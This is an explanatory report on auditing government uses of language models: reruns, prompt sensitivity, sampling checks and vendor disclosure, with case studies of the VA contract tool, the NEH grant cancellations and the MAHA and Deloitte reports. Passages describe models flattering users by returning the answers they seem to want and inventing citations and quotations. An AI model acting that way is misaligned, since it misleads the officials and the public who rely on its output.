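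Greenbaum said at the workshop that investigators who believe someone wants their data only to discredit them are reluctant to share it, and then won't answer questions about how they produced it. The Society had some reason to see Enstrom that way. But this meant that the person most motivated to find a flaw had to work from an old copy with no addresses, and his critics could then fault him for using it.

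### The debt spreadsheet

Outsiders checked one of the most influential economics papers of the 2010s, whose data raised no patient privacy concerns. In the 2010 paper, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in rich countries fell sharply once public debt passed 90 percent of GDP, the value of a year's output. Congressman Paul Ryan cited the work in his 2013 budget plan, and George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, also cited it.

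Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, assumed that Herndon was wrong and pushed him for about a month before believing him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but without saying exactly which series, years and methods they had used. At Herndon's request, they sent him their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Eleven days later, he, Pollin and Michael Ash posted their critique.

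The table shows average yearly growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, as published and as recalculated in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013).

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The famous mistake is a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and his co-authors calculated the effect of each problem separately. They found that the formula alone would have lowered average growth for debt above 90 percent of GDP only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent, not to the −0.1 percent that the World Economic Forum's guide blames on it.

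Two deliberate choices together lowered the average growth figure the most. Reinhart and Rogoff left out the early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country equal weight however many years it had spent in the top debt band. Either choice alone would have given average growth of 1.9 percent, but together they gave 0.3 percent. Without 1946 to 1949, New Zealand had only one year in the band, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4 percent. The formula error then lowered the overall average to zero, and a copying mistake that turned New Zealand's −7.6 into −7.9 lowered it by another tenth of a point.

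Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but stood by the weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that there could be an argument for it, since successive years in one country are not independent and Britain's 19 years may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument. The missing years are harder to defend, because the paper did not explain why it left them out and it included American data from the same period, when the American economy was mostly shrinking.

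The correction removes the steep drop, but growth is still a percentage point lower when debt is above 90 percent of GDP than in the band below. Herndon and his co-authors did not try to settle whether debt slows growth or slow growth adds to debt.

Herndon could not find any of this from the posted data. He needed the authors' working file, with the formulas still in it.

### How common are such errors?

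These disputes became famous because a lot of money or policy depended on them, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate. Lutter and Zorn, in *On the Benefits and Costs of Public Access to Data*, support their case for openness with an often-cited 2015 project on 100 psychology papers. In that project, 97 percent of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 39 percent of the attempts to repeat them found the original result. The attempts used new data, so they could fail through chance or because the participants were different, even if the original files contained no mistakes. Opening the files would reveal a wrong formula, but not that a result was due to chance.

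The number of errors found also depends on whether anyone looks. At the National Academies workshop, Greg Bond, who used to run a large industrial toxicology laboratory, said that the EPA audits the raw data behind companies' animal studies. He could not think of a case in which anyone else had asked for the data behind a toxicology study. If agencies published the working files from every comment docket sorted by AI, outsiders would probably leave most of them unread and concentrate on the few rules that somebody had a strong reason to check.

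## What would an outsider need to check an AI analysis?

To check how an agency sorted comments with a language model, an outsider needs a record of what staff sent to the model, what it returned and what staff did with the answers. This record is the equivalent of Reinhart and Rogoff's working spreadsheet, and an outsider with only part of it can find only some of the mistakes.

### The errors in each part

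The text that staff put into a model may differ from the comments that people submitted. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a program that feeds it a 90-page attachment may cut off the end without warning. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software engineering papers that used language models and found that only 22 described this limit and how the researchers had handled it. The model's labels won't reveal the problem, because a model will still label a letter that has been cut off. To catch it, an outsider has to compare the text sent to the model with the original comment.

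The prompt shows whether staff defined their categories. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from American Cold War crisis debates as political or military, and had 13 language models do the same. With brief definitions, agreement among the three researchers was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. After they wrote clearer definitions, with rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64, though reading the same texts a second time may have helped. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the human labels. Someone who saw only the first set of labels might have blamed the model for a problem caused by a vague instruction.

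The wording of a prompt can also bias the output. Models tend to give answers that users want to hear, as Ascher warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, so staff who write their preferred conclusion into the prompt may well get it back. He wants officials who review an output to see the prompt. An outsider needs the exact words too, because a paraphrase may not give the same result. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) compared prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, and found that the labels varied substantially on a task that called for interpretation and less on a task that depended on factual knowledge.

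The model's name and version tell an outsider which weaknesses to look for, since two models can be equally accurate and still get different things wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave different answers to 16 to 38 percent of the questions on a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Yang and Wang also had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. Every model's scores showed that the programme helped, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores. When they redid a study of Russian state television news, some models reversed its finding. A report that says only that it used "a leading AI model" therefore gives an outsider little help in checking the analysis.

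With the outputs, an outsider can find wrong labels and, in summaries, false statements, such as an argument that no commenter made. Ascher points out that how plausible a model's text sounds is only loosely related to its accuracy. Reading the summary more carefully therefore doesn't help much, and someone has to compare it with the comments.

Errors can also enter after the model has finished. Models sometimes fail to answer with one of the listed categories as instructed, and staff have to decide what their program does with such replies. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used text-search rules to match replies to categories and handled invalid replies separately. If an agency's program counts every unreadable reply as "neutral" without flagging it, the percentages will be wrong even if the model never mislabelled a comment. This step is the part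 of an AI analysis most like the faulty spreadsheet formula, and anyone with the replies and the code can check it exactly.

The record of human review shows who read which outputs and what they changed. Ascher worries that officials will rubber-stamp a model's work, partly because people tend to defer to a machine that sounds confident. If a log shows that reviewers accepted 10,000 labels and changed none, either the labels were all right or nobody looked. An outsider who finds that one label in ten is wrong can rule out the first explanation.

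Training data would be among the least useful things for an outsider to see when checking an AI analysis. Ascher's organisation asked OPM about training data, and a California law requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets, but such a summary can't show whether the model labelled a particular comment correctly. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mismatch, where a rule requires disclosures that don't serve its stated goal, a "specification gap".

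### Why a rerun won't match exactly

Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model may give a different answer when rerun, even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove all randomness.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open-weight model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one after another. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers differed more after that.

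The answers vary because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer to one person's request therefore depends a little on how many other people are using the server. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. An agency could accept that slowdown if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, but a customer of a hosted model can't rewrite the vendor's software.

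Differences between runs probably matter less for sorting comments than the Feynman test suggests, since a one-word label has far fewer places to diverge than an essay. Accuracy held steady in Najera's reruns, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports something similar for GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature. Three runs of the same task each succeeded about 96 percent of the time. But many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they give the label. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference early in that chain can change the reasoning that follows and the model's accuracy.

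Small changes to the input cause more variation than repeating the same input. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs when the input was repeated exactly at temperature zero. Slightly altering the input raised this to 57 percent. An outsider who reconstructs the prompt from a description, or copies the comments from a website with different spacing, is in effect running a slightly different experiment.

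Vendors also change and withdraw their models, and they rarely release the weights an outsider would need to keep a copy running. Angermeir's team tried to rerun published studies that used OpenAI's models. Of the 69 they identified, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, five ran, and none reproduced in full. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9 percent of the time, but the team never got above 56 percent in 15 reruns. The paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to pick one, and nobody can tell whether the original figure was wrong or the model was different. In at least four of the 18 studies, the vendor had retired a model the team needed. Most of the other failures had causes that could affect any computer analysis, such as missing scripts.

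A commenter who goes to court two years after a rule may face the same problem. An agency can avoid most of it by saving everything at the time. For each comment, the log would need:

- the full text sent to the model, including the prompt and any system prompt;
- the model's exact version, the settings and the date;
- the reply as the model returned it;
- the label that the program took from the reply;
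- any change that a person made afterwards.

An outsider who has the prompts, raw outputs, parsed results and code can recompute every percentage exactly, because everything after the model's reply is ordinary arithmetic. Asking for them is not unusual. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), for example, has all four online.

Because a log could be incomplete or doctored, an approximate rerun is still useful. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose that a rerun should count as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ. An outsider could run the model on a few hundred comments ten times and check whether the agency's saved labels fall within the range of results. This requires the same model or a saved copy of it, which is one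 reason Timoneda and Vallejo Vera favour open-weight models. They also warn that a stable result can be consistently wrong. A successful rerun is good evidence that the agency's records are genuine, but it is little evidence that the labels are right.

### How far the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. One task was to mark sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task and producing 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might care about, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels,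 and counted how often the model labels led to a different conclusion.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about 50 percent, compared with about 62 percent for conclusions picked at random. Where the human labels showed no difference between two groups, labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, showed one in 26 percent of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. High accuracy was only a partial safeguard. On one task, half the conclusions drawn from a model's labels were wrong even though the model scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure.

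The researchers also tested how easily someone could cheat. In 94 percent of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a "significant" one, and in 98 percent of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination failed to detect it. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because 18 models with at least five prompts each allow at least 90 attempts. But with only the seven strongest models, the figures were still close to 70 percent. The wrong combinations looked as plausible as the right ones, so a reader who saw only the final choice couldn't have told them apart. The researchers therefore want analysts to record every combination they try and to settle on their choices in advance.

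There are some reasons to discount the 31 percent. The models are from 2025 or earlier. A result counts as wrong even if it only moves from just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance to just outside it, and errors were most common near that threshold. The researchers also created about half of the comparisons by splitting texts according to keywords.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean report better results with models released up to April 2026. Across tasks from 14 political science studies, nearly all the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But those people were the three authors, working without training or discussion, and they concede that a trained team would probably be a harder standard to match. They also measured agreement on labels, whereas Baumann's team looked at the conclusions drawn from them. In the literacy trial that Yang and Wang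 reanalysed, the model that agreed best with the human scorers still gave a fairly low estimate of the programme's effect. So newer models have probably reduced the problem, but agreement with people doesn't show that it has gone away.

An agency's plain count of supporters and opponents is less fragile than a comparison between groups, such as a finding that small farms objected more often than large ones, because the count doesn't depend on a significance test. If an agency tries thirty prompts and publishes only the one whose results it liked, outsiders won't know the most important fact, which is that it chose the prompt for its results.

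### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose an agency receives 50,000 comments, and 1,000 of them, or 2 percent, raise an objection that it has to answer. Staff ask a model to flag those comments. The model is right 95 percent of the time, both on comments that raise the objection and on comments that don't.

| | Model flags it | Model doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment raises the objection | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
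| Comment doesn't raise it | 2,450 | 46,550 | 49,000 |
| Total | 3,400 | 46,600 | 50,000 |

The model catches 950 of the 1,000, which is good. But it also flags 2,450 comments that don't raise the objection, so only 28 percent of its flags are correct. If the agency reported the flags as they stood, it would say that 3,400 people had raised the objection, more than three times the true number. Nobody would have lied about the 95 percent. The trouble is that the objection is rare, so even a small error rate on the other 49,000 comments swamps the real cases. (A program that flagged nothing at all would be right 98 percent of the time.)

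Staff can fix the false flags by reading 3,400 comments and discarding most of them. The 50 missed comments are harder to fix because nobody will go back to them, and one might contain an argument that no one else made.

Suppose an outsider doubts the agency's 95 percent accuracy figure. They read 400 randomly chosen comments, compare each with the model's label and find 40 errors, a rate of 10 percent. The margin of error is twice the square root of (0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 2 × 0.015, so the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. If the agency's figure were right, the outsider would expect about 20 errors and would almost never find 40 by chance.

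To check how an AI labeled a set of comments, an outsider needs the comments, the labels and the definitions of the categories. They don't need the model's weights, and they can do the check even if the vendor has since retired the model. They need to draw the sample themselves, since an agency could pick easy comments. Checking 400 comments at two minutes each takes about 13 hours. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of comments, so 400 would do nearly as well for five million comments.

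It isn't always clear what counts as an error, though. On the harder tasks in Nakamura's study, the human coders agreed only a little better than chance, so some of the outsider's 40 "errors" may be comments that reasonable people would label differently. Two people should label the sample independently and report the disputed cases separately from the clear mistakes. Nakamura's team suggest publishing totals as a range, with every ambiguous text counted as a no at the low end and as a yes at the high end.

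A random sample is also poor at finding rare things. Only about eight of the 400 comments would raise the objection, too few to show how often the model misses it. Among the comments that the model didn't flag, an outsider would have to read more than 900 to expect to find one miss. It's quicker to search for likely phrases, or to run a second model and read the comments on which the two disagree. Nakamura's team found that models disagreed much more often on texts that people also disagreed about. An organisation whose members sent in comments can do something even simpler and look up how the agency labelled them.

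### What a test report should contain

An agency may already have tested its tool, and a good report of that test would save the outsider much of this work. At a minimum the report has to describe the test cases and the measure of success, because "95 percent accurate" means nothing without both. For the comment sorter, it would also help to know:

- how many test cases there were, where they came from, and whether they resembled the comments on this rule;
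- who decided the right answers, and how often two people agreed on them;
- separate figures for missed objections and false flags;
- how errors differed between kinds of commenter;
- whether the agency used the same model version, prompt and settings that it had tested;
- which other models and prompts staff tried, and how they did.

The answer key needs checking because people make mistakes too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets, in which an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong.

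A simulation by Yang and Wang shows that which records a model gets wrong can matter more than how many. They invented 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect by a known amount, set at 1.0, and had three simulated labellers search the records for it. The first was wrong 15 percent of the time, at random, and its labels gave an estimate of 0.62. The second was nearly 94 percent accurate but tended to miss the side effect in patients who took the drug, and its labels gave 0.37. The third was just as accurate but missed it mostly in the other patients, and its labels gave 1.43. The least accurate labeller therefore produced the estimate closest to the true value. A model that read lawyers' letters well and handwritten ones badly could distort an analysis of comments in the same way.

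The agency may want to keep the test cases unpublished, but it could still describe them. It may not have a test to describe, though, because governments buy many of their AI tools and often learn about their performance from the vendor.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors tell public buyers about their AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. Kuehnert's team scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them. Most vendors explained clearly enough what their product was for. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors who did give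 numbers often didn't say what data they had tested on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public test set, so a buyer couldn't compare two products. 22 of the 39 FactSheets got the lowest possible score for their answers about training data.

The form itself accounts for some of this. It is voluntary, and the coalition posts many of the completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. One vendor answered the question about performance by saying how much time its product saved on writing reports. Vendors also told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition checks the answers for completeness but not accuracy. Some buyers still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation in which they could ask for more information.

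The vendors in the study were selling to state and local governments, and federal agencies may get better answers. But even a frank vendor can't know how well its product will sort the comments on a particular rule. One vendor evaded the question by writing that results "totally depend on the use case", but this is true. To find out, the agency has to have people label a few hundred of its own comments and compare their labels with the product's.

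## What errors came to light when prompts and code were released?

The prompts of two US government tools have been exposed in detail, and neither tool seems to have gone through a test like that. One picked Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cancel, and the other picked humanities grants to cancel. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump set up in January 2025, made both in a hurry after an executive order that February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

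### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The VA, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, says it has 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started working there for DOGE on March 17, 2025. He finished the first version of a sorting tool the next day, using AI to help write the code.

The tool ran in two passes, using older OpenAI models that the VA already had under contract. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The prompt contained instructions, roughly, to keep anything that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programmes, work that VA staff could do themselves, and services several steps removed from patients. In both passes the model received only the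 first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.

In late March, Lavingia posted a version of the script on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE, had approved the idea. A source also gave reporters at the news organisation ProPublica internal files, including the code and a list of flagged contracts, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). ProPublica showed the material to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement and published its findings in June. The script had been public for about ten weeks, but no one had examined Lavingia's work in detail before.

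The list let reporters compare the model's answers with the contracts. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had used an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it had taken an unrelated number from the page. Staff did not need a model to find contract values, which were already in USASpending, a public database.

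The 10,000-character limit caused a different kind of error. One contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices". The model returned "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, but flagged the contract anyway on the assumption that the work was probably administrative.

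ProPublica also went through the prompt line by line and found that it didn't define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The model flagged several contracts for office internet service because they were too far removed from patients. It flagged many audit contracts as "soft services", in one case even though its output described the work as essential to accurate billing. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy for VA staff to take over. It flagged hardly any for DEI, probably because the first few pages of a contract rarely mention it.

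The prompt also showed which mistakes DOGE had cared about, which nobody could have learned from the list of flagged contracts alone. Every clarification that responded to an earlier error was about the model flagging too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage came from a session where a colleague had complained that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough".

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of those had been flagged, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. That overlap is weak evidence that the tool drove the cuts, because if the VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been flagged ones. The real overlap may be much larger, but congressional Democrats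 pressed the VA for details of what it had cancelled and did not get them.

Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed the short deadline and the old models, and said that VA staff had later corrected the contract values. He also said that nobody ended a contract "without human review", and the VA says that its contracting experts and senior staff review each one several times. The code doesn't show whether this review was real, and VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had been given only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

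DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May, after he gave a magazine interview about his work. Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation. The VA described the review as a "commonsense precedent" and declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

### Humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar fields. In early April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The scholars' associations and authors who sued eventually learned how DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described the process in detail in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

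NEH staff had first rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. To find more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

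*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT analysed 1,163 grants and flagged 1,057 of them, or 91 percent. DOGE kept only 42 grants, so at least 64 of the 106 that ChatGPT did not flag lost their money anyway. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, wrote to Fox that he understood DOGE also wanted to cancel projects to reduce the deficit.

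When an agency is sued, it normally has to give the court the record of what it considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword searches that Fox had also run, or DOGE's part in the decision. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and let the plaintiffs demand documents and question officials under oath. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT. The spreadsheets became public on March 6, 2026, ten months after the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, sued (ACLS, 2026).

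Checking the labels required no technical skill because each reason appeared beside the grant's description. The first four examples below come from McMahon's ruling and the last from Rogelberg's article.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Whaling museum's new exhibition | It would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
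| Restoring Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Saving recordings of Boston Pops concerts, 1958–79 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| New heating and cooling for a history museum | It helps with "providing greater access to diverse audiences" |

ChatGPT labelled similar heating and cooling grants inconsistently, which an outsider can see without defining DEI. Rogelberg counted 11 such projects in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT flagged only two. It flagged the second, a museum's plan to improve its building because of climate change, for "addressing environmental sustainability". A critic could dismiss some of the other examples as matters of opinion, because people disagree about what counts as DEI.

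McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the ruling reports no test of it. The words "at all" in the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any public exhibition has something to do with including people. Running the descriptions again with DEI defined and "at all" removed could separate the two explanations.

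Nobody at DOGE corrected the labels. The government couldn't point to any case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and spared the grant. On April 1, McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed McDonald ChatGPT's reason for flagging a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

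### What the ruling rested on

On May 7, 2026, McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE chose grants for the views it thought they expressed and for their link to the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE sorted grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits.
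- DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants at all.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases and blaming the software.

The judge called the question itself a "purely ideological filter". "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," she wrote, because DOGE marked a grant for cancellation once it had the label. Using a model that identified DEI perfectly would have been just as illegal. The plaintiffs' final motions also didn't rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions, under which absurd labels would probably have mattered most. The ruling holds officials responsible for what their AI tools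 produce, but it doesn't set a standard for how accurate those tools must be.

The outputs were very important to the equal protection finding, though. Fox's prompt doesn't mention race, but McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's only reason was a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. When a lawyer asked Fox why that was DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." The prompt alone would have shown that the question was vague, but not that the answers depended on race.

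McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not require it to pay the money immediately. Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reported that the NEH was offering to reinstate grants by the end of June. The government appealed on July 6, and ACLS told grant holders to keep filing their paperwork because the order still applied. The case is now before the federal appeals court in New York, and the equal protection finding is one of the issues, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

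### Invented references

In two other cases readers needed neither a prompt nor code, only a reference list.

In May 2025 a presidential commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children, usually called the MAHA report after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies among its more than 500 references didn't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as lead author of one, told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves on sources. The White House blamed the errors on formatting and posted a corrected version, and the health department said that the substance hadn't changed. Officials didn't explain how they had used AI, so outsiders know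 that someone probably used a chatbot but not whether it only compiled the references or also wrote the text.

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for it, at a cost of about A$440,000, on the computer system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version appeared in October, with a new statement that the firm had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood.

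The published reference list was enough to find papers that don't exist, because anyone can look up a paper in a minute or two. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is much harder. NOTUS also found citations in the MAHA report that didn't support its text, by asking researchers whose work it cited. One said the report had used her study as evidence about children's sleep, although the study had measured a hormone in college students.

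Rudge noted that when Deloitte removed an invented source, it often replaced it with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claim hadn't rested on any particular evidence. Deloitte and the White House may both be right that their conclusions didn't change, but this isn't reassuring if they reached those conclusions first and added the references afterwards.

### What these cases can't show

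The material in these cases became public through a leak, a lawsuit and ordinary publication, so none of them shows how a standing rule that agencies must publish their prompts would work. A leak contains only what the source was able to copy. The NEH lawsuit needed plaintiffs who had lost money, lawyers to represent them and a judge willing to question the government's record. Under a standing rule, staff would know from the start that strangers would read their prompts. They might write them more carefully, or they might give the revealing instructions by phone instead. Fox and Lavingia's colleagues weren't writing for the public, which is partly why their prompts were so informative.

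The closest thing to voluntary disclosure is the script Lavingia posted on GitHub. He says it led VA contractors to message him to ask why they had lost contracts or how to avoid losing them. The errors came to light only after reporters also had the list of flagged contracts and spent time examining it.

Like the famous disputes over data, these cases can't be used to estimate how often AI tools fail. Sources leak files when something has alarmed them, people sue when they have lost something, and reporters have little reason to write about a tool that works correctly. Some poor tools presumably stay hidden too, and outsiders can't judge the one whose prompts the US housing department withheld. The cases do show that serious errors can go unnoticed inside an agency, and that outsiders can find them quickly once they have the right files.

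At least one published record looks much better. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a British government team, built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations. A model proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each response to the themes. The team has published the code, including the prompts.

The first live test was a Scottish government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials checked the tool's labels, and the team reported an F1 score of 0.76. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses themes or assigns wrong ones. The officials' corrections hardly changed the order of the most common themes. In a later test on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, the British government reported that the tool agreed with a group of human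 experts 83 percent of the time, while two groups of experts agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

These results are good evidence that Consult can rank the main themes of a consultation when people check its output. They are weaker evidence that it will catch an argument that only one person made, because an F1 score of 0.76 allows for a fair number of wrong or missing labels. The team also tested its own product, and the Scottish officials started from the tool's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with them. But the prompts are public, so someone who doubts the scores can run the same code on a different consultation and have people label the responses without seeing the tool's labels.

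## What must governments disclose today?

DOGE did not use either of its tools to make a rule, so the main disclosure duty in American administrative law did not apply to them. An agency that proposes a rule has to disclose the "critical factual material" behind it in time for people to comment. If it used a computer model, it also has to explain the model's assumptions and methods. Neither requirement is in the Administrative Procedure Act, which mandates only a notice describing the proposal, a chance to comment, and a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Judges on the D.C. Circuit developed both requirements over fifty years, mostly in disputes about tests and models that agencies had not disclosed.

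### Four cases about hidden evidence

In 1971 the EPA limited new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material. To show that the limit was achievable, it relied partly on tests at a Pennsylvania plant, but it published only a brief account of them. Manufacturers got the details in April 1972, four months after the agency had adopted the rule. One company passed them to an engineer, Ralph Striker, who called the tests "grossly erroneous". The reported figure was 0.202 pounds per ton, but Striker calculated that the true figure was about 0.404, which would have put the plant over the limit.

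The EPA filed Striker's analysis with the court but didn't reply to it. Its lawyers argued that the tests had not been the main basis for the limit, although the agency had said otherwise in its published statements. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973, reproduced on Justia), the judges refused to let the lawyers replace the agency's reasons with new ones. They sent the limit back for a proper answer, and wrote that an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that are, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency". They also required critics to show why a mistake could have affected the result. A commenter who found 40 mislabelled letters in an AI-sorted docket would presumably have to do the same, perhaps by pointing to an argument in them that the agency never answered.

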